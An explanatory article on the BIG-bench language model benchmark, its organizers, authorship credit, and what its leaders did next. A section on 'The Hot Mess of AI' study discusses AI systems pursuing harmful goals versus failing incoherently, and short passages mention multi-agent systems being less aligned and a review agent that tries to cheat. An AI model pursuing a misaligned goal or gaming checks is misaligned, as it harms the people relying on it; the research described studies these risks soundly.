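# The organizers of BIG-bench: how Google's 450-author language model benchmark was run, and what its leaders did next

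## What was BIG-bench, and who organized it?

BIG-bench, short for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, is a collection of more than 200 tests of language models. Volunteers from universities and companies wrote the tests, and a group led from Google gathered them in 2021 and published the results in 2022. The organizers included three Google researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Guy Gur-Ari and Ethan Dyer.

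A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, using statistical patterns learned from enormous amounts of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. A benchmark is a set of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare models on the same test. The name BIG-bench refers to Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950, a test of whether a computer can answer questions in a convincingly human way.

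### Why researchers wanted a new test

In 2021 language models were growing very fast, and nobody knew what would result. Researchers at Google Brain, one of the company's AI groups, had introduced the transformer in 2017. This design processes all the words of a passage at once, while the leading earlier designs processed them one by one, and it let engineers build far bigger models. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion.

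OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that language models become more accurate as they grow. But researchers couldn't tell from a steady fall in prediction error whether the next model would be able to add or play chess. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) traces BIG-bench to this problem. In 2020 Dyer and others at Google Research expected large language models to have transformative effects but didn't know what those effects would be, so they asked other researchers to submit hard and varied tasks. They were especially interested in abilities that smaller models lacked entirely and larger ones suddenly had.

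*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) recounts the BIG-bench team's complaints about existing benchmarks. Once models matched human scores on a test, its maintainers often discontinued it. Many benchmarks also relied on labels from people who had neither written the task nor had expertise in its subject, which made it hard to include questions that only an expert could answer. The team wanted specialists to write the questions, and it kept the collection open to new questions.

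Another complaint was that existing tests were too narrow. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists three that BIG-bench's creators found too limited: SuperGLUE (language understanding), SQuAD2.0 (questions about a passage) and GSM8K (school mathematics). GSM8K came out only in late 2021, so this list is part of the published case for BIG-bench and can't have been part of the original motive.

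### A workshop that took tasks in place of papers

The project took shape around the *Workshop on Enormous Language Models*, held on 7 May 2021 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main yearly machine learning meetings. The workshop's abstract raises the question of whether bigger models would eventually outperform people on all text-based tasks or run into limits. It also covers the legal and ethical problems of training on text scraped from the web, and what linguistics, philosophy and cognitive science could teach people trying to measure a machine's "intelligence".

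The workshop invited tasks that participants believed would measure "uniquely human or particularly challenging capabilities", instead of the usual research papers. Teams at Google and OpenAI committed to running the tasks on their best-performing model designs, at sizes from tens of thousands of parameters to hundreds of billions. Researchers could also test their own models.

Almost no university group could afford to train a giant model. Under this format, a linguist with a good idea and no computing budget could still find out how the largest models handled it. The companies stood to get a large stock of difficult questions from outsiders.

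The plan was to analyse the experiments and report on them at the workshop, focusing on how performance on different types of task changed with model size. The full results took until 2022. According to ICLR's abstract, Google and OpenAI committed to the testing, but the abstract does not name the workshop's organizers. Organizing the workshop was a separate job from running the benchmark, so someone who did one did not necessarily do the other.

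### What the volunteers built

Published counts of BIG-bench's authors differ. Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench*, which covered the paper when it was new, gives a count of 444 authors, 132 institutions and 204 tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the same numbers of institutions and tasks but 450 authors, and Quanta Magazine also gives 450. The list most likely grew between versions, since the 2026 paper cites a 2023 edition. Most of the people listed were contributors rather than organizers, drawn in part by the promise of co-authorship.

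*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) lists linguistics, childhood development, mathematics, common-sense reasoning, biology, physics, social bias and software development among the subjects BIG-bench covered. Some tasks required models to find the single move that wins a chess game, play a role in a mock trial, unscramble the letters of a word, spot offensive passages in a mixture of Hindi and English, or match Kiswahili proverbs with English equivalents. In another, models had to name the film described by a row of emojis. The simplest models produced rambling nonsense about "a man who is a man", mid-sized models guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex correctly answered *Finding Nemo* on the first try.

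According to Synced, contributors could build a task in two ways. The simpler was to write a file of questions with target answers, and the software compared the model's output to those answers. The other was to write a short Python program that could query the model, examine its responses, and compute the probability the model assigned to a given answer.

That last measure needs a little explanation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the log probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is a sum over its pieces:

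log p(*y* | *x*) = log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …

A test can therefore register that a model leans towards the right answer even when it would have written something else.

BIG-bench tested models without retraining them for its tasks. It presented questions either without examples (zero-shot) or after a few worked examples (few-shot). The organizers also released BIG-bench Lite, a small representative subset for people who could not run the whole collection.

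Researchers tested a range of sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's PaLM (up to 540 billion parameters) and BIG-G, a Google family built on its conversational model LaMDA. BIG-G came in dense versions, which use all their parameters for every prediction, and sparse versions, which use only some of them to save computation. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* discarded some of the test results, including those for tasks with fewer than 100 examples and tasks on which every model scored zero. This left 134 tasks and 56,143 experiment records.

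To provide a human comparison, a team of people also did the tasks and were allowed to search the internet. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports that no model of any size beat the best person on any task, though the best model beat the average person on some. For example, on multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, the best model scored about 76 percent, the average human rater 61 and the best rater 100. Random guessing would have scored 25.

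Larger models scored higher, but by less than one might expect. When given three worked examples, a BIG-G model with a few million parameters averaged nearly 33 percent on multiple-choice tasks. A version tens of thousands of times larger, with more than a hundred billion parameters, averaged around 42 percent.

### Sudden jumps, and an argument about them

The organizers were most interested in what they called "breakthroughs", sharp improvements on a task once a model passed a certain size. These occurred on about 5 percent of tasks, and average scores hid them. For example, GPT-3 could not reliably do three-digit addition until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA could not until it reached 68 billion. Dyer told Quanta Magazine, "Despite trying to expect surprises, I'm surprised at the things these models can do."

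Three Stanford researchers, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, later argued that the jumps came largely from the scoring. BIG-bench marked each addition answer right or wrong, with no partial credit. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³. As *p* climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 in larger models, the score rises from about 3 percent to 73 percent, which can look like a sudden new ability on a chart. When the researchers gave credit for each correct digit, the improvement became gradual.

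Jason Wei, who co-wrote the BIG-bench paper and had compiled a list of such abilities, replied that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic thought the new analysis was clever but incomplete, because some jumps remain even with finer measures. Both objections seem fair. The Stanford result explains the sharp bend in a curve, but someone who needs correct sums still needs the larger model.

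Dyer and his colleagues on the BIG-bench team had already found that the sudden jump in performance became more gradual when they made the emoji question multiple choice. They warned in their published findings that breakthroughs depend on the details of how a task is set.

### The people in charge

Dyer's role is the most clearly documented. Quanta Magazine describes him as a computer scientist at Google Research who "helped organize the test", and places him in the group that conceived the project in 2020. The word "helped" does not specify how much of the work he did. Google Research's *Ethan S Dyer* page lists papers but not his job title or training.

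Several of those papers bear directly on the question behind BIG-bench. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), which he wrote with Jaehoon Lee, Jared Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma, offers a theory of why a model's error often falls as a power of its size or of the amount of training data. Such a law predicts a model's overall error but not whether the model can decode a row of emojis, which may be why someone working on the law would also want the tasks.

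Gur-Ari came from theoretical physics. The *Guy Gur-Ari* page of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton lists a 2014 doctorate from the Weizmann Institute in Israel and a later research stay in Princeton, where he worked on quantum gravity and black holes. At Google he led a research team that tried to understand and improve deep learning systems, according to *Guy Gur-Ari*, a WeAreDevelopers speaker biography written after he left the company. The biography gives no dates, so it doesn't show whether he already led that team in 2021.

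He and Dyer often worked together. In 2019 they published an approach to the mathematics of very wide neural networks, and later work on Dyer's list builds on it. In 2022 they helped create Minerva, a language model with extra training on technical material. It correctly answered nearly a third of more than 200 undergraduate-level problems in physics, biology, chemistry, economics and other sciences. In another paper that year, they tested whether models that had learned from short problems could solve longer ones. Ordinary additional training was not enough, but it helped a great deal to show a model a few examples in its prompt and have it write out its steps before answering.

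Sohl-Dickstein was probably the best known of the three outside this field, because he invented diffusion models, the technique behind many AI image generators. A biography published by ICLR in 2023 lists him as a senior staff research scientist in Google's Brain group, where he led a team with interests across machine learning, physics and neuroscience. His title in 2021 may have been different. He completed his doctorate in 2012 at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience at Berkeley, and before joining Google he was a visiting scholar at Stanford and an academic resident at Khan Academy, the online teaching organization. Before his doctorate, according to the biography, "he worked on Mars", but it gives no details. His listed interests include the capabilities of large language models and the theory of neural networks with very many parameters, which overlaps with Dyer and Gur-Ari's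 work.

Neither his biography nor either of Gur-Ari's two mentions BIG-bench. They show who the two men were and why the project would have appealed to them, but not what either did on it, and the evidence for their roles is weaker than the evidence for Dyer's.

Vinay Ramasesh, an experimental physicist by training who joined Google's language model research, and Aitor Lewkowycz wrote both of the 2022 papers with Dyer and Gur-Ari. Sharing a paper on mathematics problems doesn't establish that the four were BIG-bench's core team. On Google Research's *Vinay Venkatesh Ramasesh* page, Ramasesh writes about understanding what language models can do but doesn't say he organized the benchmark. Quanta Magazine's coverage identifies Wei as an author, but several hundred other people were also authors. Neither the press coverage nor these researchers' professional pages give a full list of the organizers.

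## How were tasks chosen, and who got the credit?

The organizers published an open call for tasks on 26 January 2021, with a deadline of 1 June. They promised co-authorship of the benchmark paper to everyone who submitted an accepted task. Volunteers who couldn't afford to train a large model could still take part because Google and OpenAI handled the testing, as ICLR's workshop abstract describes. The workshop took place more than three weeks before the deadline, so it could discuss only a partial collection.

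The organizers' stated aim was "either establishing or disproving possible limitations of these models", according to a passage of their call reproduced in ELLIS Amsterdam's *First Amsterdam ELLIS team participates in Google's BIG-Bench Challenge* (2021). So a volunteer could contribute something useful even if they were wrong about what models couldn't do.

The organizers specifically wanted linguists, philosophers and psychologists. They have spent much longer than machine learning researchers working out how to test understanding. A psychologist who tests a child's reasoning has to rule out that the child picked up a cue from the wording, and a language model can pass a badly designed test in the same way. A linguist can write two test sentences that share nearly all their words but mean different things.

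They also asked for tests of social bias, such as whether a model makes different assumptions about people based on their sex or religion. Ordinary accuracy scores can miss this, and there was no guarantee that larger models would be less biased. According to Synced, bias in the results often increased with model size when the context was broad or ambiguous, though it could decrease when the context was narrow and clear.

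### Submission, review and testing

The project ran on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes. A task could contain several subtasks, and each had a preferred metric, the scoring rule used for its main result. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* analysed 134 tasks, which contained 313 subtasks.

According to *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, the organizers selected tasks on ten criteria, including that a task had to make sense to humans, not already be solved by current models, and be "not solvable by memorizing the internet". Synced also lists novelty and a diverse range of topics and languages. Neither source lists the remaining criteria, which make up about half of the ten.

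The rule about memorizing matters because a model might repeat an answer from its training text without working it out. The rule about current models was awkward for many volunteers, who had to write questions that the best models couldn't solve but had no access to those models. The project's software let them try a task on publicly available models, which gave them at least a rough check.

The review process is much less clear. Synced describes it as peer review and reports that the team would keep accepting new tasks on a rolling basis after publication, but it doesn't say who the reviewers were, how many read each task, or whether they sent weak tasks back for revision. Neither press account gives the number of rejections, so the 204 tasks could be the result of strict selection or nearly everything submitted.

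Terminal-Bench, a later family of benchmarks also written by volunteers, shows how much those figures can matter. It tests AI agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Terminal-Bench reports 920 proposals for its science edition, of which the team approved 464. Volunteers submitted finished code for 386, and 70 tasks, or about 8 percent of the original proposals, made it into the first release.

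Testers then ran the tasks on language models, giving the models zero to five worked examples. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* analysed records covering 51 models from six families. Five of the families came from Google Research or OpenAI, and the sixth, Gopher, came from DeepMind, an AI company that Google's parent owned. The press accounts don't list who ran which models.

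The organizers also had to choose which tasks went into the smaller BIG-bench Lite. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* states that, as far as its authors know, nobody has disclosed how they chose. The choice mattered because a task in the subset would reach many more researchers than one outside it. The same study found that BIG-bench Lite was not the best subset of its size for predicting a model's scores on the remaining tasks.

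### Three tasks from Amsterdam

A group of students in the Netherlands described the process from a volunteer's side. ELLIS is a European network of AI research centres, and its Amsterdam unit supports student teams who enter machine learning challenges, starting with BIG-bench. On 19 April 2021, six weeks before the deadline, ELLIS Amsterdam announced a team of four PhD, seven master's and two bachelor's students. Mario Giulianelli, Jaap Jumelet and Hugh Mee Wong led the team. Five faculty members would coach it and comment on its work, and the unit offered computing power.

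By September the students had formed three teams and contributed three tasks, which they prepared to present at an online seminar on 5 October. ELLIS Amsterdam's *ELLIS AMS team showcasing results in the BIG-bench challenge* (2021) describes all three.

The metaphor task has two parts. In the first, the model is given a metaphorical expression in English and has to match it to a correct literal paraphrase. In the second, it is given the literal paraphrase and has to match it to the metaphor. To use an invented example, a model that links "buried" only with digging will struggle to match "The committee buried the proposal" to "The committee made sure nobody discussed the proposal." Testing both directions gives some protection against a model that has merely learned to favor literal-sounding answers.

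For another task, the students collected short passages of English fiction in which the relationship between two characters is never stated. The model has to answer "What is X to Y?" with one of 25 labels, which range from family to professional relationships. For example, a reader might work out from who gives orders and who apologizes that one character is the other's employer.

The third task asks yes-or-no questions about situations that break the rules of the real world, as a science fiction story might. The students chose situations that models were very unlikely to have seen before. This directly addresses the criterion about memorizing the internet, since a model that relies on what is usually true will get the questions wrong. The format's weakness is that random guessing gets about half of them right.

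All three team leaders appear on the BIG-bench paper's author list, so for them the exchange worked as the organizers had promised.

### Why the paper is "Srivastava et al."

*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* lists all the BIG-bench paper's authors in its references, alphabetically by first name, from Aarohi Srivastava to Ziyi Wu. Other researchers therefore cite the BIG-bench paper as "Srivastava et al.", although the order doesn't show who led the project.

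The organizers are scattered through the middle of the author list. Ethan Dyer is followed a little later by Guy Gur-Ari, then by Wong and Jumelet from the Amsterdam team, and then by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. The list doesn't show which of these five helped run the benchmark and which led a student team.

Many scientists infer each author's role from the order of names on a paper. In neuroscience, according to the news site The Transmitter, the usual shorthand is that the first author did all the work, the last supervised, and those in between played smaller supporting roles. Reading the BIG-bench list this way would make Srivastava the main author and Wu the supervisor, but they are first and last only because the list is alphabetical by first name.

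Sorting the BIG-bench author list by first name makes it easier to mistake the order for a ranking, because the surnames (Srivastava, Rastogi, Rao, Shoeb, Abid) don't look alphabetical. In *Large publishing consortia produce higher citation impact research*, Thelwall (2019) tested for alphabetical order by measuring the share of neighbouring authors whose surnames are in the right sequence. A random list scores about 50 percent, and a list sorted by first name should score about the same, so someone applying this test to BIG-bench would probably conclude that the order wasn't alphabetical and might look for a ranking.

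### Was equal listing fair?

There is a good practical case for listing authors alphabetically. Thelwall examined 3,927 research groups that published repeatedly with at least 20 authors, and found that 22 percent listed authors in nearly perfect alphabetical order and another 38 percent did so in part. He argues that alphabetical order is a logical solution because a large group on a long project probably can't measure everyone's relative contribution precisely. This problem was especially bad for BIG-bench, because it is hard to say whether a set of chess positions deserves more credit than a set of metaphors, and several hundred people would have had an interest in the answer.

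Scientists disagree about what should earn authorship. *‘Big team’ science challenges us to reconsider authorship* (Coles, DeBruine and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two policies. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors expects every author to contribute substantially to the writing and to other parts of the work, approve the final manuscript, and be accountable for all of it. Some large projects credit every contribution, however small. BIG-bench was much closer to the second policy. Under the first, a volunteer who wrote an excellent task but none of the paper's text would probably not have qualified as an author.

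Another advantage of the one-task rule was that BIG-bench's volunteers knew from the start, in January 2021, what they had to produce to earn authorship. Martinig, Burk and colleagues (2025) complain in *Dragon Kill Points* that researchers often join a project without knowing what will qualify them as authors, which leads to disputes when the paper is finished.

It may also have helped with diffusion of responsibility, where people who share a job can each assume that someone else will do it. Each BIG-bench volunteer had a self-contained job and got nothing for leaving it half done. *The Advantage of Big Team Science* (Vaidis, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 experienced managers of large collaborations, mostly in psychology and related fields, who rated diffusion of responsibility as the most frequent and severe difficulty of working with volunteers.

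The rule treats very different amounts of work as equal. Contributor Ryan Teehan's page *Projects* lists three tasks made with Vinay Prabhu and Nick Roberts. One tests whether a model can recognize humour in a name altered by a single edit, another uses unusual word order, and the third consists of riddles in Kannada, an Indian language with relatively little text for models to learn from. By that list, these three people made as many tasks as thirteen students did in Amsterdam. The difference in work between any of these contributors and an organizer who worked on the project from 2020 to 2022 must be much larger, and the author list doesn't show that either.

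Credit matters because scientists use authorship to decide whom to hire, promote and fund. Thelwall concludes that evaluators can't identify individual contributions in huge physics and astronomy collaborations that list authors alphabetically. Coles and colleagues single out project management as a role that science has traditionally undervalued, and in BIG-bench the organizers did that work. Vaidis and colleagues say that a bigger team often creates more coordination work, so recruiting hundreds of volunteers probably added to the organizers' work, which was the least visible in the project.

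Handfield and Zollman (2025), in *The Evolution of Scientific Credit*, argue that author orders that ignore contribution discourage people from working together. They model two researchers whose ideas are worth 1 in total if published separately and 1 + *c* if published jointly, where *c* is the gain from collaborating. The scientific community divides the credit by estimating who did what, partly from the order of names. In the model, author orders that reflect contribution produce more successful collaborations than orders that ignore it. One reason is "main contributor resentment", in which someone who expects to do exceptional work may decline to collaborate because they know the author order won't show it.

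This probably didn't happen to BIG-bench, which attracted hundreds of authors. For an outside volunteer *c* was enormous, because working alone meant having no results from the largest models, and even a small share of the credit was better than that. If anyone resented the terms, it was more likely the organizers, who had set them. Another of Handfield and Zollman's results may explain why the organizers accepted them. In the model, orders that ignore contribution tend to take hold when the people who give up a better position also have the most to lose if the collaboration fails, and without volunteers the organizers would have had no benchmark.

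### Points, labels and stricter review

Terminal-Bench tried to measure contributions with points. Under the rules in its *Contributing* document, an accepted task earned two points. An adapter, which lets users run another benchmark through Terminal-Bench, earned six, and engineering work earned one to six. Contributors became eligible for authorship at six points, and those with fewer might be mentioned in the acknowledgements. The project leads decided the final author list and its order, using the points and "other intangible contributions".

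One accepted task was enough for authorship on BIG-bench, but it would have earned only a third of the points needed on Terminal-Bench. The comparison isn't exact, since a Terminal-Bench task also needs a working computer environment, a solution and tests. Under the points system, people who build and maintain the software can also become authors without writing a single task.

Points also have drawbacks. Someone has to decide that an adapter is worth three tasks, and the leads can still override the totals. Martinig and colleagues, who favour points, recommend that a team agree on the weights at the start and keep a shared record that members can challenge. A small research group can manage that, but Coles and colleagues describe a study with 243 researchers collecting data in 44 countries, where tracking everyone's work centrally would have required a large investment. The team instead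 asked people to describe their own contributions, which leaves room for exaggeration.

BIG-bench's organizers could have kept their promise to every volunteer and still added a short list of who ran the project, without judging whether a chess task was worth more than one about metaphors. Thelwall notes that large biomedical teams often put the main contributors at the beginning and end of the author list and everyone else alphabetically in the middle. Terminal-Bench 2.0's contributor page also labels people's roles, listing two co-leads, then the contributors, then two advisors.

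Terminal-Bench has since moved back towards BIG-bench's rule. For version 3.0, it promised acknowledgement for even one accepted task, because difficult tasks had become so much harder to write, and ordered contributors by the number accepted. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench Science* offers co-authorship to scientists whose tasks it accepts. Terminal-Bench differs from BIG-bench in its reviewing. For version 3.0, it describes automated checks, trial runs by AI agents, including one that tries to cheat, and expert reviews, and it names its eight senior reviewers. Only 70 of 920 proposals survive, so a single accepted task is evidence of serious work. Neither press account reports BIG-bench's rejection rate, so it is unclear how much can be inferred about a BIG-bench author from a single task.

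## What became of the organizers and their benchmark?

Language models outscored human raters on much of BIG-bench within months of its release in June 2022. The best model in the original tests had already beaten the average human rater on about 65 percent of the tasks. That average was fairly easy to beat, since raters who know nothing about a subject lower it.

In October 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues published *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*. They picked 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater, and named the set BIG-Bench Hard. Two of the 23 match tasks that Ryan Teehan lists among his projects. The original testers had mostly asked models for an answer straight away. Suzgun's team had the models write out their steps first, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. With this method, Google's PaLM beat the average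 rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and OpenAI's Codex did so on 17. The original tests had underestimated what language models could do because many tasks needed several steps of reasoning.

By early 2025 the leading models had nearly perfect scores on many of the 23 tasks. Researchers call this saturation: the scores are so high that the benchmark no longer tells the best models apart. Mehran Kazemi and colleagues at Google DeepMind responded with *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which replaces each of the 23 tasks with a much harder one that tests a similar skill. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which for scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is

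*H* = *n* / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*ₙ)

A model that scores 90 percent on one task and 10 percent on another has an ordinary average of 50 percent but a harmonic mean of only 18 percent, so a strong result on one task can't make up for a bad failure on another. In February 2025 the best general-purpose model scored 9.8 percent and the best model specialized for reasoning scored 44.8 percent. Those scores are too old to be a good guide to the models of late 2026.

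Sohl-Dickstein thinks the decline started even earlier. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene* (2025), he introduced himself as one of BIG-bench's organizers and recalled that researchers had claimed superhuman performance on parts of it "before we even published the paper". He didn't name the researchers, but he may well have had Google's PaLM paper in mind, which came out two months before the BIG-bench paper and reported that its model beat the average rater on a selection of the tasks. If so, "superhuman" meant better than the average person, and some of the first researchers to make the claim were at Google, which had organized the benchmark.

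### Sohl-Dickstein on what a score is worth

By the time of that talk, on 15 August 2025, Sohl-Dickstein was a research scientist at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. ICLR's 2023 biography listed him at Google, which merged its Brain group into Google DeepMind that year, and a paper he wrote with Dyer and other Google researchers came out in December 2023. He probably moved in 2024 or the first half of 2025, but he may have left Google earlier, since papers often appear after an author has left.

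Sohl-Dickstein had written about the trouble with scores in a November 2022 blog essay, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*. It starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. He goes further and argues that if people optimize the measure well enough, the thing they care about gets worse. Schools that teach to a standardized test, for example, may at first teach children more, but if they push further they start to drop everything the test leaves out.

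Machine learning researchers call this pattern overfitting. Early in training, a model improves on both its practice examples and new ones. Later it keeps improving on the practice examples but does worse on new ones, because it has begun to learn quirks of the practice set. Engineers' remedies include stopping training early, adding noise, and limiting the model's complexity, and he suggests that institutions could borrow them.

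In 2025, an audience member asked Sohl-Dickstein whether models could be getting better at benchmarks without getting more useful, a concern the essay raises. He said this was hard to rule out entirely. His main argument against it rested partly on "vibes" and partly on models improving on every benchmark at once. He added that people who insist something is missing, but can't devise a test for it, have a high burden of proof.

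The breadth of the progress is good evidence against overfitting to any one test, but weaker evidence against a flaw that most tests share. Nearly all benchmarks use tidy, self-contained questions with checkable answers, and a lot of real work isn't like that. Sohl-Dickstein also said he doesn't do much benchmarking any more.

### His forecasts and advice

The talk was mainly about how fast AI is moving and what young scientists should do about it. He cited benchmarks as part of his evidence. Models didn't match people on a benchmark from 1998 until 2015, but they passed people on one from 2019 in 2023. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions written by specialists, models went from roughly random guessing in 2023 to beating PhD students in their own fields about two and a half years later.

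He also cited the evaluation group METR, which times skilled people on tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was doubling about every seven months, a pace that would bring it to a full day's work by early 2027. Models reached that length sooner. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the doubling time had shrunk to about 3.6 months.

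One listener objected that the start of an exponential curve looks like the start of a curve that later flattens. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that growth can't go on forever, but for him the question was whether it would flatten before or after AI reached human level. He thought physical limits such as energy were still very far off.

If his forecast is right, a researcher might work extremely hard for two years on something that a model could by then do in three days. He recommended focused projects in relatively large collaborations, which can move fast. He admitted that this discourages open-ended exploration, and called that "horrifying". He also told students to let AI tools write their code and criticize their drafts, and to stop planning careers as if they didn't believe their own predictions.

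He urged neuroscientists in particular to study AI models, since they already know how to investigate a thinking system and can look at every part of an artificial one. He was much less confident about how people would use the technology than about what it could do. Among other measures, he wanted laws requiring companies to test whether their models could help with biological and cyber attacks and to publish the results. He also wanted the economic gains to be shared, for example through a universal income.

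He thinks early choices matter a great deal, and gave email as an example. Two scientists proposed a common standard around 1980, and people can still write to anyone with an address. Nobody did the same for chat until a decade later, and chat users are still confined to separate apps.

### Will advanced AI fail coherently?

Sohl-Dickstein later studied what kind of mistakes capable models make. *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026), by Alexander Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, tested whether a model might fail by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal. Much writing on AI risk instead describes a system that pursues the wrong goal with great skill.

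They asked models the same questions many times and split the errors into two parts. Bias is the error that remains when one averages over all the attempts, and variance is the scatter between attempts. For a numerical answer *y* with correct value *t*, the average squared error is

E[(*y* − *t*)²] = (E[*y*] − *t*)² + Var(*y*)

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The researchers define incoherence as the variance divided by the total error, which gives a number from 0 to 1. Incoherence is 0 for a model that picks the same wrong answer every time, and 1 for a model whose answers vary widely but are right on average.

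The tests covered multiple-choice science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a simple optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. In every setting, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its failures became. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no better than smaller models, and in several experiments they were more incoherent.

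The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They think this makes it relatively more important to work on mistakes in the goals developers set during training.

Incoherence is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as total error falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, which makes its incoherence 25 percent. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.03 has an incoherence of 60 percent, yet it makes far fewer errors and is more consistent. The result also comes mostly from tasks where the model is trying to get the right answer. A model that had learned a harmful goal might pursue it quite consistently, and we can't tell whether it would from wrong answers to science questions.

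Sohl-Dickstein had mentioned related work in his August talk. He and his collaborators had compared single AI agents with organizations of many agents, and found that the organizations were more capable but generally less aligned with what people wanted.

### Dyer's work on reasoning

Dyer continued to study what language models can work out for themselves. He and Gur-Ari helped build Minerva, a 2022 model that got better at mathematics partly through voting. The model wrote many solutions to the same problem, and the researchers took the most common final answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this raised the largest version's score from about 34 percent with one attempt to about 50 percent. Voting works because a model can reach many different wrong answers, while correct solutions all reach the same answer. It doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

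The December 2023 paper *Beyond Human Data* took this further and sought to train models on more reasoning than people had written down. In its method, a model writes many solutions to a problem, and a program keeps only those that reach the right answer or, for code, pass the tests. The model then trains on these solutions, and the cycle can repeat.

Models trained this way did better on mathematics and programming problems than models trained only on solutions written by people, and larger models gained more. With repeated cycles, the models kept improving on the problems they were trained on, but their scores on new problems levelled off or, in programming, fell. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, had described this pattern in his essay a year earlier.

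dblp's *Ethan Dyer*, a page in a computer science bibliography, also lists him among the authors of Google's reports on PaLM 2 in 2023 and Gemini 1.5 in 2024. Those reports are good evidence that he was still working on Google's largest models after BIG-bench. They don't show where he works in late 2026, and his present post is not established.

### Gur-Ari leaves for a start-up

Gur-Ari left Google and became chief scientist of Augment Code, which he co-founded in 2022, the year the BIG-bench and Minerva papers came out. The company made AI tools for professional programmers. According to Augment Code, Gur-Ari had contributed to the PaLM models at Google, and his co-founder Igor Ostrovsky had been exploring generative AI at the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures since 2021.

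He described how he got there in AI Native Dev's *RAG beats Fine-Tuning in learning your code base*, a podcast recorded in January 2025. At Google he first worked on models that process images. He and his team switched to language models after GPT-3, because people could get it to do a new task with a few examples and no extra training. He and many others still expected mathematics and programming to need special methods. Then Minerva, built with the same general methods as other language models, did well enough to pass university entrance exams. He reasoned that those methods would probably work for code too.

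The commercial argument was that a start-up would have an advantage over its competitors if it could give a model the right parts of a company's private information. In Cerebral Valley's *Augment Code is Your AI Coding Agent for Real-World Codebases*, an interview from around the end of 2025, he says that large companies hold huge amounts of code and design documents that no public model has been trained on.

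Augment's customers typically had millions of lines of code, too many for a model to read at once. Gur-Ari estimates that a line takes about ten tokens, the small chunks of text that models read, so even a model that can read a million tokens at once can take in only about 100,000 lines. Training a model on each customer's code is also difficult, because there is too little code for the model to learn from without just memorizing it, and programmers keep changing it.

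Augment settled on retrieval after spending months on each of two other approaches. Its software indexed a customer's code in advance and searched the index every time a programmer typed a character, then passed the most relevant pieces to the model. The search and the suggestion together had to take around 300 milliseconds. Programmers could also search by describing what a piece of code did, without knowing its name.

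### His view of coding agents

In *Code Context is King*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from around spring 2025, Gur-Ari said he hadn't written a line of code in several months because Augment's agent wrote it all. But he also said that "nothing good would happen" without a person to steer the agent, and that models weren't yet good enough to build a product from a list of requirements.

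The host asked about a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would soon write nearly all code. Gur-Ari thought three to six months was too quick but expected it to take less than three years. He was right about at least one company, Anthropic. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reported that figure from a securities filing, along with a shift among the company's engineers towards directing and reviewing the work. Anthropic is unusually keen on using its own product, so other companies may well be behind.

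Gur-Ari couldn't predict what software development would look like in three to six years. Augment still hired junior programmers, but he recommended careers tied to the physical world, such as robotics or mechanical engineering, because he thought AI would take longer to disrupt them.

His ideas about measurement had also changed greatly since BIG-bench, which had 204 tasks. He advised people building AI products to start with just 10 to 20 high-quality examples that they had labelled by hand and understood thoroughly. He evaluated Augment's own tools by whether programmers kept using them and how many of the automatic code reviewer's comments they acted on. He called data from real users "the holy grail" for training, since it shows exactly what people are trying to do.

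These methods suit a company with one product and many customers. They wouldn't have worked for BIG-bench, which was meant to find out what models might be able to do before anyone had found a use for it. But they avoid the problem that Sohl-Dickstein's questioner raised in 2025, because a programmer who finds a tool useless will stop using it, whatever its test scores.

### The sale to Harness

Augment's tools were expensive to run. Gur-Ari said that one instruction to an agent could set off ten or more requests to a language model, and he expected use to grow faster than prices fell. The company charged $30 or $60 a month, but some of its heaviest users cost it far more. It had raised about $250 million, which gave it time to look for a better pricing model.

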